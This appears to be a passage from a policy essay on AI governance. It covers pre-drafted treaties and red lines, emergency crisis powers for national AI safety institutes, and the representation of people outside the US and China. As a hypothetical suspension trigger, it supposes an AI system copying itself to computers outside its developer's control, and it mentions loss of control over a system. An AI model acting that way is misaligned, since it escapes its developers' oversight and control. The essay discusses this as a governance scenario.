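Governments could settle some of this before an emergency. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) that a binding global agreement is close to impossible today. The US has little reason to limit its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspectors looking at confidential model weights. They expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over a system, and recommend preparing for one now.

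Diplomats would draft treaties in advance and keep them ready. American officials did this with hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, drafting an agreement to phase them out years before governments adopted it in 2016. The AI drafts would include agreed "red lines", such as an AI system helping to design a biological weapon, and crossing one would trigger a planned response.

Each government would also have crisis powers that take effect automatically under conditions set beforehand. Officials could demand data from a company, temporarily restrict its operations, and open emergency channels to other governments. National AI safety institutes, which now mostly do research and testing, would become public authorities with a formal role in a crisis. Courts would limit these powers, and officials would have to use them openly.

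Suppose a law let a safety institute suspend an AI system for 72 hours after confirming a specified trigger, such as the system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Only a judge could extend the suspension, and the legislature would have to vote within 30 days on whether anyone could train a more capable system. The periods are invented, and the vote goes beyond the crisis powers Wilkinson and colleagues propose, which are temporary and apply to systems already in use. Without such a vote, however, the country would deal with the emergency and then carry on as before. In June 2026 Anthropic faced an order with no published trigger and no prior hearing before a judge.

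A crisis does not always lead to good rules. Wilkinson and colleagues think the 2008 financial crisis produced new banking rules because it hurt all the major powers, people largely agreed on the cause, and institutions with authority already existed. Covid-19 killed far more people but led to few lasting international rules or institutions, partly because governments argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame. An AI disaster could easily lead to just as few if the US and China disagreed about its cause.

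The plan also suits a banking failure or a damaging cyberattack much better than a crisis that people might not survive. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". Its most useful part may be the work that can start now, since a safety institute with money, trained staff and legal powers could also enforce a limit on training before anything went wrong.

### People with no vote in the matter

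The US has about 4% of the world's population, and the US and China together have about 21%. So nearly four in five of the people who would live with the result have no vote in either country, and often no influence there.

Some of them experienced this on a small scale with the June directive. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos early that month, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days because of a decision in Washington. The US government also does not want to share such decisions with a global body. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" as part of the US delegation's message in February.

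Nuclear testing is a much worse precedent. In 1954, fallout from the Castle Bravo test sickened people in the Marshall Islands, which the US governed on behalf of the United Nations. The islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. They had a formal way to object, which most people affected by AI lack, but the US kept testing there until 1958.

It is hard to say what consent would require. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, then nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. Requiring each person to agree would not work, because people far from where AI is built could object to the risk of extinction if development continued, or to a delayed cure for their cancer if it halted.

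People in other countries might not choose to wait either. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many governments in poorer countries care more about access to chips, data and AI systems than about writing their own rules. If the United States halted AI development for the good of humanity, these governments could see it as a rich country keeping the benefits from them.

A more realistic standard is representation, meaning that other governments would see the same safety evidence as the US and China and would vote on where to set a limit and when to lift it. MIRI's draft treaty falls short of this because it gives only the US and China vetoes over the training limits. The Netherlands and Taiwan could bargain for more because they are home to companies that the chip industry can't do without, and so could the EU, which can keep a model out of a market of 450 million people. Kenya has no comparable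 leverage over the US or China.

The US and China have the most power over AI, but people elsewhere put more trust in the EU to regulate it. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China.

An assembly could at least find out what the rest of the world wants. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change had 100 members, chosen by lottery to roughly match the world's population. A similar assembly on AI would have about four members from the United States and 17 from China. Its answer would not be binding, but no one has yet put the question to a fair sample of the people it affects.
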